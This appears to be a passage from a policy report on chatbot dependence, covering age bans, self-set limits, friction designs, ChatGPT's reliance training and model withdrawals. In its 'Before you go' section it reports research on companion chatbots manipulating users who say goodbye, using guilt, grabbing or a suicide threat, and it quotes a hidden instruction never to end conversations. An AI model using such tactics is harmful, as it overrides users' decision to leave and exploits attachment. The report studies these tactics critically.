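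The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI had relied on users to enter their own birth date, and Hwb, a Welsh government education site, warned that they could easily enter a false one. The company said it would add its own age-detection model and outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, still describes enforcement as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that minors get access.

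Nobody seems to have published figures on how many minors the checks caught, or on whether those who lost access were better off. We can learn little from the time limit either, because it lasted less than four weeks and kept shrinking.

### What happens when access stops

The ban upset some teenagers. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*.

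Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected many more such accounts. They narrowed 895,600 Reddit posts to 3,930 that teenagers had probably written, and took 17,053 passages from them. One user described having a panic attack after waking up to find a chatbot site unavailable. Another had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access to the app because they were a minor. A third kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable.

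These accounts show that losing access can be very distressing, but not how common that distress is. A teenager who panics during an outage is more likely to post about it than one who doesn't mind. The researchers' keyword search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and they told the language model that extracted the passages to prioritise dependence and distress. The collection would therefore contain many unhappy users even if they were rare among all users. The researchers also inferred age from clues such as mentions of school. Above all, they don't know how many teenagers had the same experience but didn't write about it. If 1,000 of Character.AI's two million minors had posted about their grief, that would be 0.05% of them, but the share who grieved could be many times higher.

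*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared what people wrote before and after 30 changes to companion services, including shutdowns, removed features and age restrictions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on the services' Reddit forums rose immediately. These reactions tended to be worse when a change removed more of what sustained users' relationships with their companions, and when the company gave users less help with the transition, such as a way to export their data.

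The overall rise results partly from how the researchers chose the events. They included a change only if it had already provoked a documented negative reaction or if users had lost their companion completely. Upset users may also post more after a change, which would raise a forum's average even if nobody else felt worse. The differences between events are more useful because they suggest ways to reduce the harm.

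Warning people that an AI interaction will end appears to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who knew beforehand felt less loss, especially if they were strongly attached. Who ends the relationship also seems to matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of companion users' online communities, found that people who ended the relationship themselves, with clear finality, were better able to find closure. People who blamed the company for a change that seemed reversible could get stuck trying to undo it. Those who chose to leave were probably more ready to go, but there is still some reason to expect that a limit people set themselves will hurt less than one imposed on them.

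A break from chatbots can also reduce loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty of them. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also reported seeing more people in person, and some of them asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. There was no significant effect on time spent working or on emotional state. Two weeks later the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey, and more of the one-day control group had dropped out.

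The participants were very different from the teenagers on Reddit. They had agreed to stop for $40 a week, they knew when they could start again, and 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The trial is fairly good evidence that ordinary users can take a break without harm, but it doesn't show that someone in love with a companion could. The benefit was larger for people with older accounts but didn't depend on how long people used AI each day, which is another reason to doubt that minutes are the right thing to limit.

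### Where banned users go

After Character.AI's announcement, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers went there to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) quotes Dennis Colley, whose site HereHaven opened in January: "People are leaving Character.AI. I’m totally trying to capitalise on it." Colley said the site's core users were aged 16 to 25. Many such sites check age only with a tickbox. Seewa AI, which one man built in three weeks, told users their conversations were encrypted, but he could read all of them.

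Adults also switch services. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that several users frustrated with restrictions and deletions had left a particular platform but hadn't given up companion chatbots.

The scale of this displacement is unknown. One developer said his site, OpenCharacter, had drawn users from Character.AI's forums and now had 100,000 users. Even if all of them were banned minors, which is very unlikely, they would be only 5% of the two million. But there are dozens of small sites and some large uncensored ones. Attachment may also keep some people from switching. One user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues could have recreated a character elsewhere but expected it wouldn't feel like the same companion. A ban is harder for someone like that to get around, but also more painful.

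### Bans as product recalls

Several American bills would go further than Character.AI did. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would bar minors from chatbots that simulate human relationships. The CHAT Act would let minors use them with a parent's consent. A New York bill, S9051, lists features it treats as unsafe for minors, such as emotional appeals and remembering personal information.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) argues that a chatbot ban for minors is better understood as a recall, because the product can come back once the company has made it safe. Chatbot companies test their products on the public, without first having to prove them safe as drug companies do. In Bernstein's system, a company would have to show that its chatbot has proper guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

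Bernstein gives two good reasons not to wait. A company that makes its chatbot less addictive may lose users to one that doesn't, so a rule has to apply to every company. Delay also lets more children form attachments that will be painful to break, which fits the evidence on lost access. In reply to the objection that minors will evade a ban, Bernstein says the aim is to make exclusion the default, not to stop every child. Companies would have to verify ages, and a product that reached minors without adequate safeguards could be recalled. If companies moved abroad to escape the rules, app stores could remove their products.

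The comparison with recalls is a weaker answer to the charge of paternalism. Engineers can test whether a car's brakes work, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a chatbot disrupts a child's social development, and a convincing study could take years. A recall that keeps a 15-year-old from using a chatbot until 18 is a ban. The evidence of harm is also less settled than the brief suggests. The brief cites Phang and colleagues for the claim that heavy use increases loneliness, but they didn't randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT. The case for testing new companion products before children use them is still strong, because it doesn't depend on showing that existing products have done widespread harm.

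### The case for choice and defaults

Virginia's legislature asked its technology commission, JCOTS, to study two chatbot bills. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) also recommends legislation but puts more weight on choice. One of its six principles is to "enable user choice and autonomy" through defaults that respect privacy and options that suit different preferences. Others are to regulate design features instead of content, make companies share information, and review laws after they take effect.

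JCOTS gives reasons not to rely on age alone. It found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, and limited scientific evidence about minors. It also concluded that the distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from features such as flattery and prolonging conversations.

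That conclusion is a serious problem for a ban on companion chatbots. If the law covers only products sold as companions, a teenager can have the same relationship with a general assistant, but extending it to every chatbot capable of a friendly conversation also takes away help with homework. Rules about features avoid this problem because a company could remove messages that beg users not to leave and keep everything else.

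Relying on user choice also has a weakness, because few people change settings and an easily changed default may do little for users who are already dependent. Users who know they have a problem need an option that is now missing, to set a limit they cannot easily undo.

### An illustration: one user's limit over three evenings

Suppose a general chatbot offered the following limit. The design is invented, and nobody has tested it.

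1. The user sets a daily limit of 60 minutes for companion conversations.
2. A lower limit takes effect at once.
3. A higher limit takes effect only after 24 hours, as with deposit limits on British gambling sites, and only if the user confirms it.
4. Crisis help and practical tasks stay open and don't count towards the 60 minutes.

Ruth, who is 34, usually talks to a companion chatbot she calls Leo for two and a half hours every evening and goes to bed later than she wants to. On Sunday afternoon, she sets a time limit.

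On Monday, Ruth starts at 9 p.m. and gets a warning at 9.55. At 10 p.m. the conversation stops, and she sees a message that she chose this limit. She asks to raise it to 120 minutes, but she can only confirm the change in 24 hours. She can still use the chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord, so she does that and goes to bed.

**Tuesday.** At 10 p.m. the limit stops her again, just as the 24 hours run out, and the service asks whether she still wants 120 minutes. This timing is a flaw in the design, because people tend to ask for more time when they are tempted, and exactly a day later they may well be tempted again. It would be better for a confirmed increase to start the next day, as in the Phone Dashboard experiment, so that Ruth would be deciding about Wednesday evening rather than the next hour. Under that rule, she keeps the limit.

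Later that night, she gets bad news about her father and writes that she can't see the point of living. The chatbot keeps the conversation open and tells her how to reach a helpline. Some users might feign a crisis to get more time, but that would only partly weaken the limit, whereas shutting out someone in real danger could be fatal.

At 10 p.m. on Wednesday, Ruth opens another companion app and talks to a copy of Leo for 40 minutes. The first company's records show that her use has fallen from 150 minutes to 60, but her total across both apps is 100 minutes, so she has really cut 50. The other 40 minutes, about 44% of the recorded fall, moved to the second app. She still gets to bed earlier than she used to, but if the second app's owner reads users' chats, she has less privacy than before.

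A blocker like the one in Zhao and colleagues' trial could have kept her off the other app on Wednesday, but it would also have blocked the letter to her landlord on Monday. A chatbot company can distinguish between kinds of conversation but can't see what its users do elsewhere. A phone can close every chatbot, but its software would need to read the screen to distinguish a letter from a love scene. A shared register like GAMSTOP could apply one limit across companies, but it would also record who is worried about their relationship with an AI.

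### Who decides what counts as companionship

Someone has to sort Ruth's conversations by type. If the company does it, an automated system has to examine all of them, including those about her work and health. The company would then hold a record of how much time she spends on companionship each day, which a hacker or a divorce lawyer might want. China's rules on human-like AI already require similar monitoring to detect dependence.

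The system will also misclassify some use. Asking Leo to help with the letter could count as practical use or companionship. If the system mistakes 5% of practical use for companionship, someone who works with the chatbot for four hours loses 12 of their 60 companionship minutes before the evening.

Companies already sort conversations to some extent. Claude can give users a monthly recap of their conversations if they let it build a memory from their chat history. Anthropic never includes counts or percentages for distress-related topics in these recaps, a sensible precaution given how sensitive such records are.

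Letting users sort their own conversations would be less intrusive. Ruth could mark her conversations with Leo as companionship, and the service would count only the minutes she spent in them and delete the count each night. She could get around the limit by starting a new, unmarked conversation, but Leo's memory of their past chats would be unavailable there. Only crisis detection would still need to examine what she writes, as it does for trusted contacts. On an app used almost entirely for companionship, a simple timer would be enough.

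### The autonomy questions for adults and for minors

| Question | An adult's self-set limit | A parent's quiet hours in ChatGPT | An age ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's own | The parent's, though the teenager agreed to link accounts | The company's or the state's view of what is good for minors |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | By not setting it; after that, only by waiting a day or using another service | By unlinking the accounts, which the parent will hear about | Not openly, but often by lying about their age or using another service |
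| Is it open about itself? | Yes, if it explains what counts towards the limit | Yes | Yes, though users may not know how the company estimates their age |
| Whom does it catch? | Only people who ask | Only teenagers in families that link accounts | Every minor, and adults who must prove their age |
| Are they competent adults? | Yes | No, though some nearly are | No, except for adults whom the age check gets wrong |

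A self-set limit isn't coercive, and adults who want one can reasonably complain that chatbot companies don't provide it. Companies should offer it with short delays and always let people save their conversations. Trusted Contact also respects adults' choices, because they pick the contact and can remove that person at any time.

ChatGPT's quiet hours suit a 17-year-old better than a 13-year-old. An older teenager should be able to opt out as long as the parent is told, but a younger one should need the parent's agreement. A daily cap would also help families whose problem isn't late-night use.

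Age bans are harder to judge. China's limits on gaming probably reduced older teenagers' play without clearly improving their lives, and a ban on companion chatbots could have the same result. But the possible harms are more serious than those of gaming, and young children are less able to understand what a companion chatbot is. That is enough to justify keeping young children away from chatbots that simulate romance or plead with users to stay, but not to justify the same restriction for a 17-year-old who writes stories with a chatbot character. A company that cuts minors off should warn them well in advance, let them keep their conversations and direct them to people who can help.

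## Friction and changed defaults inside a chatbot conversation

Quiet hours and age bans determine whether someone can talk to a chatbot at all, but a company can also change the conversation itself. A chatbot can suggest that a user call her sister or try answering a question herself first, which a slot machine or video feed can't do. Companies and researchers have tried making each exchange take more effort and changing how a model responds by default. They could also remove replies meant to keep people from leaving.

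### Six ways to make a chatbot less convenient

A six-second delay on opening Instagram works partly because many openings have no purpose. People usually open a chatbot because they want something from it, so friction there is meant to keep them thinking. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six designs on 24 adults. Each person wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power, one with each of the six designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no chatbot.

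| Condition | Rise in sense of ownership over the ordinary chatbot (5-point scale) | Memory of the text, compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2.71 | Best recall |
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 | Better recall and recognition |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Better recall |
| Replies are one sentence long | 1.38 | Better recall and recognition |
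| Replies disappear after 15 seconds, until the user reveals them again | 1.21 | Better recall |
| The user drafts an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 | No clear gain |
| The user must hold down four keys to read a reply | 1.00 | Better recall |

All six frictions increased workload and time. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word rule added 3.41 minutes. Drafting an answer first did little to improve memory, perhaps because people could still copy the finished prose they received afterwards.

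On average, writing with the chatbot under any of the frictions also took longer than writing alone. Writing alone gave the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall, so someone who cared only about those two things would have done better without the chatbot. The study didn't grade the paragraphs, so the chatbot may have improved them in ways it didn't measure.

Friction only got in the way when it made people spend their effort on the interface instead of the writing. Holding four keys took both hands, so one participant couldn't scroll. Another ran out of time before finishing a reply and had to reveal it again. Under the 20-word rule, one person complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and another padded prompts with strings of repeated letters. The same design could also help one person and hinder another. Questions helped people who were still forming a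 view but frustrated a participant who already had one and wanted evidence for it.

Many participants wanted to turn friction on and off as the task changed. ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, is an example of such optional friction. It takes users through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer.

The experiment tested reliance on a chatbot for writing and provides no direct evidence about emotional dependence. It is relevant to the young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey who couldn't start a project without consulting a chatbot, although a one-hour session can't show whether friction would make them less reliant a month later. Some of these designs might backfire with a companion chatbot. People who got one sentence at a time sent about six prompts per paragraph, compared with about two for the ordinary chatbot. Working this way may help someone build an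 argument, but quick, short exchanges could make a late-night conversation with a companion harder to leave.

### Training ChatGPT to point to other people

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond differently to users who seem exclusively attached to it. The company wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy from worrying use and describes good and bad replies. Clinicians reviewed the definitions, wrote ideal responses and rated the model's answers. OpenAI then trained the model further and released the new version on 3 October 2025.

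In the company's example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and says they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes these conversations easier.

That is open persuasion, which even Mill allowed. But the reply also says that ChatGPT can "be here anytime", and its closing question invites another message. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, treats phrases such as "I'm here whenever you need me" as engagement hooks. OpenAI's model answer might therefore fail another group's test for the same problem. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

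On OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), another AI model graded each reply by checking whether it contained anything that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence forbids. A reply could therefore pass without mentioning other people. OpenAI also built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any other model would score better on those cases, so the increase probably overstates the improvement in ordinary conversations.

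Dependence may become apparent only over weeks, across conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, but it covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

These grades rate the replies and don't show what users do after reading them. Users may call a friend, ignore the advice or move to an app where the subject never comes up. OpenAI could find out which by giving the new replies to a random half of the users it flags and asking both groups, some months later, how much time they spend with other people.

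Kirk and colleagues did measure people, in a trial that varied a model's warmth. Warmth had no detectable effect on psychosocial health and didn't make the models more helpful, and participants gradually came to find the cool models more engaging. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cool one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

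A less warm default would therefore probably reduce attachment with little downside for most users. But attachment peaked with moderately warm models and was lower with the warmest, so a company that slightly toned down an extremely effusive companion might make people more attached to it. The trial also didn't test advice to see other people, so it supports only part of OpenAI's approach.

### Can users see the steering, or refuse it?

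OpenAI has published its aims, so a curious user can look them up. Within a conversation, how easily a user can notice steering depends on its form. Advice to call a friend is obvious and easy to ignore, but a cooler tone is much harder to notice because users can't compare the reply with the warmer one they would otherwise have received. Using a cooler tone is close to the hidden influence that Hausman and Welch object to, even if the motive is good.

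ChatGPT has also overridden users' choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation. This is easy to defend when someone may be in danger, but harder when an adult is sad about a break-up and has deliberately picked the model they find most comforting.

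For many of the people who complained, that model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default from May 2024. OpenAI removed it when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back within days after protests. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is probably several hundred thousand people, and it excludes anyone who wanted the model but had no access.

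In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent". Among posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also appealed to rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. Lai takes this as a sign that losing the choice turned private grief into a public campaign. That is plausible, but only 31 posts used such words, and people who write "forced" may already be inclined to talk about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt.

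A company is entitled to stop offering a product, and GPT-4o's users could still talk to other models. But they had no time to prepare for the first removal, and reversing it may have made the second loss worse by making that seem reversible too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* linked seeing a loss as reversible to difficulty in moving on.

OpenAI's announcement didn't mention dependence as a reason for the withdrawal, but Wu points out that the company had earlier listed less emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's advantages over GPT-4o. If reducing reliance was part of the reason, OpenAI should have told the people it was trying to protect.

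OpenAI has promised fewer "preachy" replies, and ChatGPT users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings make a less warm default much easier to justify, because adults can change it.

### Does AI support help more when people choose it?

The protesters wanted to choose whom they talked to, and there is some evidence that choice affects how people experience a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI or a stranger for five minutes. The analysis covers 944 people.

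People who had chosen the AI rated it well above a stranger for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. People who had chosen a human rated the AI and the stranger similarly for empathy and enjoyment. An automated check found the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. This might help explain why GPT-4o users called later models "cold", while *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison of the models, disputes that the later ones had lost empathy. A replacement that users didn't choose may feel colder even if its words are just as kind, though Shi and colleagues didn't test replacing one AI with another.

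The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. The researchers randomised the partner but did not randomise the opportunity to choose. People who picked the AI already thought it less judgmental than a human, and that opinion could explain their higher ratings even if choosing had no effect. A better test would take people who all prefer an AI, let half of them choose it, assign it to the rest, and also measure how they were doing weeks later.

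Shi and colleagues also used data from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which shows that use can change what people choose. At the start, 25% of participants said they would pick an AI to discuss personal issues, and 82% a human (they could pick both). A month later, the figures were 32% and 77%. The share picking an AI rose from 32% to 43% among people assigned personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned non-personal ones. The trial didn't test whether choice makes support more helpful.

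Some of this change may be sensible learning. In the short experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human. But when using warm chatbots has helped create a preference for them, that preference is weak evidence that warmth is good for people. Asking people what they want before they have used a companion for long, and again after a break, would give a better idea of their own goals.

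### "Before you go"

While OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point users towards other people, some companion apps try to stop them from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in long ones. An app can use these goodbyes to detect when a user is about to leave.

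The researchers then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. The rates were 13.5% at Chai, 26.5% at Character.AI, 31% at Replika and 59% at PolyBuzz, with Chai the lowest of the five and PolyBuzz the highest. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints of something still to come and descriptions of physically holding the user back.

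De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Another 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
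| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| The user hasn't given an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that amounts to about three messages and 82 seconds. Curiosity kept people in the conversation when the companion hinted at something more to say, while anger drove some of the replies to the other tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, as though they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

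These participants were paid, had been instructed to say goodbye, and had known the companion for only 15 minutes. The experiment can't show whether such replies keep attached users up at night or make anyone dependent. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 young adults with much stronger ties, who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. They describe companions that coaxed users into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One produced a suicide threat when the user suggested breaking up. A group this small can't show how common such behavior is, but a threat like that could keep an attached person in the conversation for far longer than 82 seconds.

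Competition between apps is unlikely to solve the problem. People said they would abandon an app that grabbed or pleaded with them, but the most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing to say, made them no more likely to leave the app than a neutral reply did.

### Would a ban restrict the firm or the user?

The case for banning these replies is that a ban would restrict only the company. The user has already said they want to leave, and without the plea they could still stay and talk for as long as they liked. If people don't enjoy the extra minutes, they would lose very little under a ban.

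This is right about the typical case, but some users want a clinging character. People write interactive fiction on apps such as Character.AI, and they may want a jealous vampire who grabs the heroine's arm, or a serial story that ends every evening on a cliffhanger. A ban without exceptions would restrict these users as well as the firm. It could also prohibit ordinary politeness, since *EUDAIMONIA*'s list of engagement hooks includes "Come back anytime". *EUDAIMONIA* recognises the difficulty by giving its graders a separate instruction for users who have explicitly asked for a companion or a chatty friend.

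A narrow rule would avoid most of this. When a user clearly says they are leaving, the chatbot should let them go, unless they have asked beforehand for a character who behaves otherwise. Even then, a goodbye outside the story should end the role-play. The user has to make this choice beforehand because someone who agrees to stay after a plea may only be giving in to it. China's rules already forbid companies from keeping a conversation with a companion chatbot going once the user has asked to end it.

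Regulators would do better to test what an app does than to ask what its designers intended. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the replies came from instructions, training or neither. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, found one that read "Never end or suggest ending the conversation". But a model could also learn to discourage users from leaving without such an instruction. A regulator could send each app a few hundred goodbyes and count the replies that do this, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Flourish's result suggests that a company can pass such a test.

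### How the three changes answer the autonomy questions

| Question | Friction in each exchange | A manner that discourages exclusive attachment | No pleas when the user says goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal does it serve? | The user's own, if they switch it on | The company's, though some users share it | The user's own, since they have said they want to leave |
| How easily can a person refuse it? | By switching it off or using another chatbot | Advice can be ignored and tone adjusted, but users can't always prevent a switch of model | They can simply keep talking |
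| Is it open about itself? | Yes, because the user meets the obstacle directly | The advice is; a cooler tone may not be | Yes, if the company publishes the rule |
| Whom does it catch? | Everyone who uses it, including people who have already done their thinking | People who seem attached, some of them wrongly, or everyone if the default changes | Companies, and also users who want a clinging character if there is no exception |
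| Are they competent adults? | Yes, in the experiment | Most are, though some may be in distress | Most are |

Friction works best as a mode people choose for work they want to learn from or call their own. Imposing it on every exchange would mostly annoy people who need a quick answer, and many would go elsewhere.

ChatGPT's changed manner isn't coercive, but the service should tell users when it switches models and why. An adult who has heard the advice to see friends and doesn't want it again should be able to turn it off, except in an emergency. Repeating the advice every evening would be nagging and could make a lonely person feel worse.

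None of these experiments included anyone under 18. A teacher or parent could reasonably choose the questions-only design for a 14-year-old's homework, since the point of homework is to do the thinking. It is harder to excuse a chatbot for pleading or using guilt at a goodbye when the user is a child. The exception for fiction should also be narrower for children, because a nine-year-old may believe that leaving really hurts the jealous vampire, even though a 17-year-old may know it is only a character.
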